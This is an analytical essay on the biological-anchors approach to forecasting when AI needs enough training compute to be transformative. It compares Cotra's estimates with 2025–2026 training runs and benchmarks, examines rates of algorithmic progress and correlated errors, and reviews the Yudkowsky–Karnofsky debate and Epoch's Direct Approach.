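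Press reports allow a rough guess at Astra's training compute. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days but gives no source, so this figure could be wrong. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and large runs often reach 30 to 40 per cent of the rated speed. On those assumptions, the run used between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, or about twice that if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers.

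More compute has not always produced a better model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements.

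### What the two biological counts predicted

If the lifetime count is a floor, nobody can train a human-level system with less than 10^24 physical FLOP, a count that isn't adjusted for algorithmic progress. Nobody has done so. This only weakly supports the floor, because forecasters who expected a much higher requirement would also have predicted that models trained with so little compute would fall short.

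Models have already been trained with more compute than the floor, so the floor can no longer delay human-level AI. GPT-4 took about 21 times the lifetime count of 10^24 FLOP. Even the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^17 FLOP/s, gives 10^26 FLOP for an upbringing, and Epoch AI reports that Grok 3 passed that level in February 2025. Carey's much higher median for 18 years of brain simulation was about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 4 nearly reached and Astra may have passed. Human-level AI did not appear as soon as companies passed 10^24 FLOP, which is evidence against the lifetime count as a best guess of the compute needed, but not against it as a minimum.

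The evolution count has had no comparable test. Grok 4's total training compute is 14 orders of magnitude below 10^41. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data center, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, Colossus 2 could perform the operations of one upbringing in 11 minutes, but would need about two trillion years for the evolution count. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even if that growth could continue, training compute would take another 20 years to rise from 10^27 to 10^41.

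Comparing only final training runs with evolution could be misleading, because evolution was a search and most of a developer's search happens in earlier experiments. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion. At Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that would buy 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if chips had since become ten times cheaper to use, the total would be about 10^28 FLOP, 13 orders of magnitude below the evolution estimate.

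If a human-level system were trained with 10^28 FLOP, that would show that the requirement is below the ceiling of 10^41 FLOP, without anyone having to use that much compute. We still wouldn't know whether rerunning evolution with 10^41 FLOP would have worked.

### How fast algorithms have improved

The network method's medians are for 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster has to convert the compute used in a later training run to its 2020 equivalent before comparing them. That conversion depends on how quickly algorithms have improved, which is disputed.

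*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several measurements. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A study of image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months.

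Benchmarks make it hard to measure progress over long periods, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later ones score close to 100 per cent on easy tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

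score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent and gives 50 per cent when C equals D. The values of C were 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.09 for GPT-4.5, 2.51 for Grok 4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues used this scale to derive rates of algorithmic progress that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The scale treats capability as a single number, although some companies' models do better at programming and others at images.

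Other estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses roughly two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. One approach tracks the least compute anyone needs to reproduce an ability that some model already has. This can fall very fast, since later developers know that the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Converting to 2020 terms instead requires the amount of compute that 2020 methods would have needed to match a new frontier model. Nobody has trained that comparison model, and doing so would take far more compute than the original. The first approach's rate is probably too high for this conversion. At 60-fold a year for five years, Grok 4's training run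 would be worth about 4 × 10^35 FLOP in 2020 terms, more than Cotra's median for the medium-horizon case.

The lower rates may also be too high. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most gains at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute. It found that algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the whole period it studied, but that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. An average rate could therefore be badly wrong for any particular company, including xAI.

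*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Whitfill's argument that correcting for bias could reduce that figure about tenfold. The correction would lower the annual gain from about 2.5-fold to 2-fold. The paper's experiments showed that the measured rate depends on the older algorithm used for comparison, and that several improvements together can yield less than the product of their separate gains.

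### Real runs in 2020 terms

Threefold and sixfold a year are reasonable rates of progress to try, though neither is a firm limit. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so five years of progress multiply its compute by 3^5 = 243 or 6^5 = 7,776. For Astra, the calculation below uses six years of progress and a rough figure of 10^27 FLOP.

| Model | Physical FLOP | 2020 equivalent at threefold a year | 2020 equivalent at sixfold a year |
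|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^30 |
| GPT-6 Astra (rough guess) | 10^27 | 7 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^31 |

Cotra's median estimates for the network method were 10^31 FLOP with a short horizon, 3 × 10^33 in the genome variant, 3 × 10^34 with a medium horizon and 10^38 with a long one. At the lower rate, Grok 4 is below the short-horizon median by a factor of about 80 and Astra by a factor of about 14. At the higher rate, Grok 4 is below that median by a factor of less than three, and Astra is above it by a factor of about five.

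The short-horizon case may therefore be close to its first real test. If a run using five times the median compute failed to produce transformative AI, that case would become less likely but wouldn't be ruled out, because Cotra's distribution extended several orders of magnitude on either side of the median. The medium- and long-horizon cases remain untested at either rate.

Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime method was 10^27 FLOP before her efficient-markets update and about 10^28 after it. Grok 4's converted total is at least ten times the higher figure. If Grok 4 was not transformative, her low weight on the lifetime method looks justified, at least for the kind of algorithm that companies now use.

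Larger data centers should soon make the choice of rate less important. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A three-month run using the whole site would use about 1.4 × 10^28 physical FLOP. Even at a rate of threefold a year, that run would be worth about 3 × 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms.

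### Testing the floor with a small model

Companies can also test the floor by measuring how much a model can do after less than 10^24 FLOP of training. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's method, applied to the model's benchmark scores, gave an even lower estimate of 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model was far below GPT-4 by that measure.

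Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, did better for a similar amount of compute. It has about 4 billion parameters, and Alibaba reported training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

That is slightly less than one upbringing and about a twenty-fourth of GPT-4's total. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba reported about 56 per cent for the small model when it reasoned at length before answering, compared with about 39 per cent for the original GPT-4. GPT-4 still had broader knowledge, scoring about 86 per cent on MMLU, a test that covers dozens of school and university subjects, compared with about 73 per cent for the small model before fine-tuning. The small model's science score partly reflects the extra compute it used when answering, which training FLOP does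 not include.

Alibaba trained the small model on text and also used larger Qwen3 models as its teachers. One of these has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. By the same formula, training that teacher took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the combined total to about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the floor applies to a first human-level system and everything it learned from, this total is the one to compare with 10^24. It is above the floor but only about a quarter of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

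GPT-4 was not human-level, so matching some of its scores with less than 10^24 FLOP does not disprove the floor. But developers can now get much more from a given amount of compute than they could in 2020. If someone trained a human-level model with 10^27 FLOP, developers would need a thousandfold gain in efficiency to bring the requirement down to 10^24. That would take a little over six years if efficiency grew threefold a year, or about four if it grew sixfold. The floor would be false if they then got below 10^24 without using a larger model as a teacher.

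### Why Cotra's forecast was too slow

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then compared the model's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025. In February 2026 Scott Alexander published a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten that applied much of Crox's criticism to Cotra as well. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

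Over five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold at the expected rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate, a difference of about 230-fold. Most of this difference comes from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow by 30 per cent a year, while Crox used a tripling each year, and over five years those rates differ by about 65-fold. Faster growth in physical compute, which Crox put at 3.6-fold a year, accounts for the rest. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices fairly accurately but left out the trend towards longer training runs.

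She had based her rate for algorithms mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet measurements, which imply growth of 68 per cent a year, and had adjusted it downwards. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that AlexNet was a poor standard because older designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms appear to contribute little. They appear to account for almost all of the improvement when the target is harder.

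When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. Alexander noted that this matched the prevailing mood, but matching current opinion doesn't test the model. The new date still depends on unverified estimates of how much compute is enough, such as 10^31 or 10^34 FLOP, because Crox's data cover only how quickly effective compute grew.

By 2022, Cotra had already moved her timeline to 2040, about ten years earlier than her original median, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander guessed that she would now give an even earlier date.

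### Whether the models of late 2026 are human-level

If the best models were already human-level, about 10^27 physical FLOP would have been enough, and most of the network method's estimates would be too high. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company did not formally make the claim in its launch materials.

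The most striking evidence in Brockman's favor is Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96 per cent of the levels. In 2020, Cotra had pointed out that no model could learn a complex new game in minutes. But Astra's success does not support the genome variant, because its training run cost $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae, which is hundreds of times what Cotra calculated for such a model.

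Astra earned the 99.9 per cent in a setup that let it keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, which discards that reasoning, it scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said the result does not prove general intelligence, because the test's games are closed and have fixed rules, unlike the real world.

Results on realistic work are less impressive. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The College Fix reports that Berkeley researchers built the exam from more than 1,500 tasks drawn from 55 occupations. Before Astra's release, every system they tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5, scored zero on the exam's hardest tier.

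The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from a best score of 2.5 per cent when the index began. The comparison did not include Astra.

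Newer models have also fallen short. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. The models included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two with the highest overall scores on its capability index. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One organisation's work is a narrow sample, but it includes the kind of research that a human-level system should be able to do.

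The models' abilities are also uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the original Astra scored a record 170 points on the mathematical part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. These results do not fit a definition of human-level AI that requires a system to match people across nearly all cognitive work. Someone with a weaker definition, such as superhuman ability in several important fields, could reasonably say that the 2026 models meet it.

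Even if existing models are not human-level, a shortage of training compute may not be the cause. Astra's two scores on the same games differed by 37 percentage points because of a change in how much of its reasoning it could keep, with no additional training. Better memory and tools might also make an existing model much more useful at work. If such changes were enough to reach human level, the necessary training run would already have happened, and forecasters would have recognised it only afterwards.

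## Whether the three estimates can be combined

A forecaster needs one probability distribution for the compute requirement to predict a date, but the methods' medians are many orders of magnitude apart. Cotra combined the methods by weighting each one by the probability that the true requirement lies roughly where that method predicts.

| Method | Weight | Median FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
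| Lifetime | 5% | 10^27 | 5% |
| Network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 25% |
| Genome variant | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 35% |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 65% |
| Network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 90% |
| None of these | 10% | Above the evolution estimate | 100% |

Cotra set two of these weights by subtraction. She first judged that there was a 90 per cent chance that the compute in the evolution estimate, or less, would be enough, and an 80 per cent chance for the long-horizon estimate. She used the ten-point difference as the weight for evolution. She then chose weights for the four methods that need the least compute, which left 15 per cent for the long horizon. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the methods was right.

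She interpreted the methods broadly. She would count a method as right if researchers succeeded with an amount of compute well within its range, even if their training run looked nothing like the one she had described.

### Rival hypotheses or repeated measurements

The result is a weighted mixture, which treats the methods as rival hypotheses, like suspects in a crime. If three suspects are 150, 155 and 190 centimetres tall, the culprit has one of those heights, and no suspect has the average height of 165.

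Averaging makes sense for repeated measurements of one quantity, such as readings from three thermometers in the same room, because their errors partly cancel. If three estimates are each typically wrong by three orders of magnitude, for unrelated reasons, their average will typically be wrong by 3 ÷ √3, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude.

The biological counts don't behave like repeated measurements of one quantity. Two measurements with errors of that size would typically differ by about four orders of magnitude, but the lifetime and evolution counts differ by 17. The lifetime count covers a single brain's learning, while the evolution count covers the search that produced such brains. It's also unclear how to average the estimates. Averaging the exponents of the lifetime count, the medium-horizon estimate and the evolution count gives about 10^33 FLOP, while averaging the amounts gives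 about 3 × 10^40, which is simply a third of the evolution count.

### What the methods have in common

Similar totals from several methods would be strong evidence if the methods' errors were unrelated. But *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a shorter version of Cotra's argument, states two premises that all the methods need: compute is the main bottleneck, and AI companies are not much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If the bottleneck is something else, such as training environments or an undiscovered algorithm, every method can give the wrong date for the same reason.

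All the methods also rely on the same rough conversion of nervous systems into FLOP/s, whether for human brains or for nematodes.

The estimates also share part of their allowance for human engineering. Cotra estimated how artificial designs compare with brains, and used the resulting distribution in the network method, in the genome variant and for the uncertainty in the evolution estimate. She then added a further spread of about five orders of magnitude to the lifetime and evolution estimates, with a longer tail towards higher totals for the lifetime estimate and lower totals for the evolution estimate.

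All three estimates are based on one example, humans. Our genes, brains and upbringings are parts of a single history in which human-level intelligence evolved, so studying each separately doesn't provide three cases. If the human way of producing such intelligence turns out to take an unusually large or small amount of computation, all three estimates could be misleading.

Cotra also considered the estimates together when adjusting them. She raised the lifetime estimate by three orders of magnitude, partly because of how compute grows in her network formula. She left the evolution estimate at 10^41, partly because lowering it by several orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon network estimate of 10^38. That seemed strange to her, because the evolution method is supposed to describe a less efficient search than the one used to train neural networks. The order of these two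 estimates is therefore partly her choice and cannot count as independent support for either.

### Following one error through the sums

Suppose that each signal at a synapse takes ten times as many operations to reproduce as forecasters think. The brain's rate rises from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, and the nematode's rises tenfold as well. The lifetime and evolution counts both go up by a factor of ten. The network method is more sensitive, because a tenfold faster network also has ten times as many parameters and needs more training signals. With a scaling exponent of 0.8, the increase is:

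10 × 10^0.8 ≈ 63

| Method | Original FLOP | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime count | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Network, short horizon | 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Genome variant | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^36 |
| Network, long horizon | 10^38 | 6 × 10^39 |
| Evolution count | 10^41 | 10^42 |

The genome variant rises only tenfold because the genome fixes its number of parameters. All the estimates move in the same direction, so averaging them would not cancel the error. Other errors affect only one method. A wrong count of nematodes changes only the evolution estimate, and a wrong horizon length does not change the lifetime or evolution estimates.

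### How many independent estimates there are

Statisticians can express this overlap as a number. If n estimates are equally uncertain and every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging them reduces uncertainty as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for experts whose errors are related, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. For three estimates, each typically wrong by three orders of magnitude, the formula gives:

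| Correlation r | Effective number of estimates | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.7 orders of magnitude |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 2.8 |

At a correlation of 0.8, three methods give about as much information as 1.15 independent ones. Adding more methods of the same kind would hardly help, since the equivalent number of independent methods can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 1.25.

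The shared brain conversion alone does not produce a correlation that high. If it is uncertain by one order of magnitude, and the lifetime and evolution estimates each have a separate uncertainty of five orders of magnitude, the correlation is 1 ÷ (1 + 25), or about 0.04. It would reach 0.5 only if the shared uncertainty were as large as the separate ones.

The errors in the evolution and child-development estimates could be correlated, because both estimates depend on how engineers' methods compare with nature's. Most of the five orders of magnitude of uncertainty comes from doubt about how well artificial methods work. The correlation could be high if methods that learn less efficiently than a child also tend to search less efficiently than evolution, or close to zero if the two kinds of efficiency are mostly unrelated. Nobody has measured how they are related, so a forecaster cannot justify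 a narrow range on the grounds that it combines several estimates.

### An interval that needs no independence

Treating the two biological counts as bounds avoids the problem. The true requirement cannot be both below 10^24 FLOP and above 10^41, so the two ways for the interval to fail never happen together. If they have probabilities a and b:

probability that the requirement is inside the interval = 1 − a − b

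This holds however closely the errors in the two counts are related. Cotra put b at about 10 per cent. Someone who agreed and put a at 20 per cent would be 70 per cent confident in the interval. If b were 25 per cent, which she considered defensible, that confidence would fall to 55 per cent.

A forecaster still has to estimate a and b. The probability a is the chance that the requirement is below the floor, which can be smaller than the chance that one of the floor's premises is false. For example, an artificial learner might be twice as efficient as a child and still need more than 10^24 FLOP because it has no inherited starting point.

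The disadvantage of the interval is its width of 17 orders of magnitude. A better estimate of the brain's rate would not necessarily make it narrower, since a tenfold correction to both counts would move the interval to between 10^25 and 10^42. At a constant rate of growth, the time compute takes to cross it is:

years = 17 ÷ log10(annual growth factor)

Compute for the largest training runs passed 10^24 FLOP around 2021. If it grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the ceiling of 10^41 FLOP in about 31 years, around 2052. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take about 16.5 years, until around 2038. Neither rate is likely to last that long. At Cotra's 2020 price, 10^41 FLOP would cost 10^24 dollars, about ten billion times the world's annual economic output.

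The slower rate is the growth in physical compute, and the faster one includes algorithmic progress. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* argues for using physical compute alone. The ceiling's premise is that companies will be about as efficient as nature by the time they have nature's compute, which would require them to improve their algorithms along the way. If a forecaster counts those improvements again as extra compute, the forecast date for reaching the ceiling will be too early. The post adds that Cotra considered this a reasonable assumption.

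It also shows how to narrow the interval without assigning weights. Instead of all animals, it counts brain-sized individuals over shorter stretches of evolution, at roughly 10^24 FLOP per life:

| Generations | Individuals alive | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^31 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 10^35 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 10^39 |

The post gives each case a range of four orders of magnitude. It describes the ranges as centred on companies being as efficient as nature, but these totals are at the bottom of the ranges. The smaller cases give a much lower ceiling because they start from animals already close to human, and the total leaves out the compute engineers would first need to build such animals.

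### Whether biological figures constrain engineering

All of this assumes that the amount of computation in nature is relevant to how much engineers will need. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that it is almost irrelevant. He wrote the essay as an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters, so he invented their replies.

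Yudkowsky's main example is the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky argued that brains and future AI systems will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them looks reasonable only because people don't know how either one works. He made the same argument about evolution, which searches by trial and error, whereas researchers understand at least some of what they are doing.

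Combining several such estimates did not reassure Yudkowsky, who wrote that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available hardware, but they have no good measure of researchers' knowledge and know almost nothing about how much hardware each level requires. Researchers' knowledge mostly increases, so a hardware estimate based on a method that needs little knowledge will usually be too high. He therefore thought it was a mistake to put the evolution count at the centre of a distribution, as if the truth were equally likely to be on either side.

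Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that most of this criticism did not apply if forecasters used the estimates as bounds. If some expensive way of building transformative AI will work and becomes affordable in 2060, researchers will by then either have used it or found something cheaper. An approach that nobody has thought of yet could bring the date forward, but 2060 would still be a valid upper bound.

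This is a good answer to the claim that two processes must be similar before one can bound the other. A bicycle and a car use energy in different ways, but a cyclist's time is still an upper bound on how long the drive should take, provided that the car is at least as fast. The 20-watt example shows why that condition matters. Engineers have not matched the brain's energy use, so someone who took 20 watts as an upper bound on the power needed to match a brain would probably have been wrong. A bound on compute requires evidence about compute, such as AlphaStar's success with less computation than the world's nematodes perform in a second.

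Karnofsky's argument also requires the expensive method to work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he expected a model with GPT-3's exact architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that architecture would probably be enough, given decades to develop new techniques and training environments. Progress since then favours Karnofsky, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and are still large neural networks. But developers have also changed how they train and run these models, so nobody has tested the exact case Yudkowsky described.

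In the reply, Karnofsky conceded that Cotra's report contains no positive argument to change the minds of people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. His own case against early dates was mostly that nobody had offered strong evidence for them. The bound is therefore useful only as an argument against people who think that AI is too remote to worry about.

Karnofsky and Cotra also used the result differently. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra agreed that undiscovered methods made her dates too late, but thought that other simplifications made them too early, so she treated the output as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against a central estimate than against an upper bound, because an unknown method that probably needs less compute would move the centre.

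They also disagreed about the track record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Charles Platt's half-joking law that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead, which matched Cotra's median. He suspected that adjustable inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress, had helped her reach it. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that several people had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. He also thought that Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020 would look impressive if human-level AI arrived by mid-century. The different medians weaken the charge that the method always produces thirty years, but they also show that its results depend heavily on who uses it.

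### How much the weights matter

In Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander claimed that the dispute over the different estimates hardly mattered. He wrote that keeping only the network method with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out.

Cotra gives a total weight of 35 per cent to the three methods with the lowest estimates, 30 per cent to the medium-horizon network, and 35 per cent to the methods with higher estimates. Because the weights on either side of the medium-horizon network are equal, the median of the mixture should be close to that network's estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

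But that balance depends on Cotra's judgments, and other reasonable judgments would change it. Cotra gave an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon estimate or a lower one would be enough, but could see how someone might put that chance at one in three. If that person kept her 90 per cent for the evolution estimate or a lower one, the weight on evolution would rise from 10 to 57 per cent. The median would then be near 10^41 FLOP, more than six orders of magnitude higher. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that is a delay of nearly 12 years.

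The outer methods also affect the chances of very early and very late dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's full forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. The 10 per cent weight on "none of these" caps the last figure at 90 per cent. Keeping only the middle estimate would remove that cap, even if the median stayed the same.

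In a different criticism, discussed on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was a complicated way of assuming that computers will keep getting cheaper, because with enough growth they will be able to do anything, including replaying evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model was still useful for calculating when the compute would be available. He agreed with nostalgebraist's broader point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two numbers.

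A simple calculation supports that broader point. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. Training compute would close that gap in about 20 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Using the wrong growth rate would therefore shift the date by about nine years. At the slower rate, an error of five orders of magnitude in the requirement would shift it by about the same amount.

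Marius Hobbhahn had identified this weakness by 2022, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for the rates at which compute became cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and he thought these should be distributions that changed over time. Forecasters use the same rates to convert each method's compute estimate into dates, so an error in the rates affects all the methods, and changing the weights could not correct it.

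Yudkowsky questioned whether algorithmic progress can be a multiplier at all. He calculated that if the compute required halves every two to three years, 2006 methods should match the best results of 2021 with about 50 times as much compute. He found that absurd, because researchers in 2006 had only just begun to train deep networks successfully. The later estimate that efficiency triples every year would make the multiplier about 14 million over the same 15 years. That is easier to believe, but some advances may make tasks possible that the older methods could not have achieved with any affordable amount of compute.

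### An upper bound without biology

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which does not count neurons or animals. They objected that Cotra's model has many free variables and that its estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. The model also makes no predictions about systems below human level, so researchers cannot test it before AI reaches that level.

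The Direct Approach starts from human-written text. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's long passages from human work, the model is at least as competent as the people it imitates. Competence does not require imitation, since a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. The compute needed to imitate people should therefore be an upper bound on the compute needed to match their performance.

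To estimate that compute, they use DeepMind's scaling law for how well a language model predicts text:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which measures how much evidence an average token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

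As the excess loss falls, the judge needs to read more before deciding. Ignoring the small chance that the judge reaches the wrong verdict, the length is roughly:

tokens needed = slowdown × ln(odds) ÷ excess loss

The odds are 9 to 1 if the judge wants to be 90 per cent confident. The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than a perfect judge.

Barnett and Besiroglu based their inputs on guesses from Epoch's staff. The slowdown ranged from about 10 to 290, and the length at which imitation would become transformative ranged from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 53 and 21,000 tokens, require an excess loss of about 0.0056. With the constants DeepMind fitted, a model would need about 3 × 10^34 FLOP to reach that loss.

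That matches Cotra's medium-horizon median, but the match is weak evidence for either figure. Requiring a passage ten times as long multiplies the compute by about three million. The Direct Approach can give estimates from about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with the highest slowdown and the shortest passage, to about 4 × 10^44 FLOP, with the lowest slowdown and the longest passage. That range is as wide as the one its developers criticised.

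The advantage of this estimate is that experiments could narrow its range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person had written it. Researchers could then measure the slowdown by comparing how much text the volunteers and a perfect judge would need. They also suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing its predictions with the compute that programs actually needed.

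The Direct Approach does not depend on the brain conversion or on whether evolution was lucky. But it still treats human performance as the target and compute as the main constraint, and it assumes that developers can find enough suitable data. Like Cotra, Barnett and Besiroglu had to lower the probability of compute requirements that companies had already exceeded without producing transformative AI, and had to make assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast a date.

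The greatest overlap is with the network method, because both extrapolate scaling laws for neural networks many orders of magnitude beyond the models used to fit them. Both would fail if those laws broke down. The evolution count does not depend on scaling laws, but it is more than six orders of magnitude above 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so it cannot confirm that figure.
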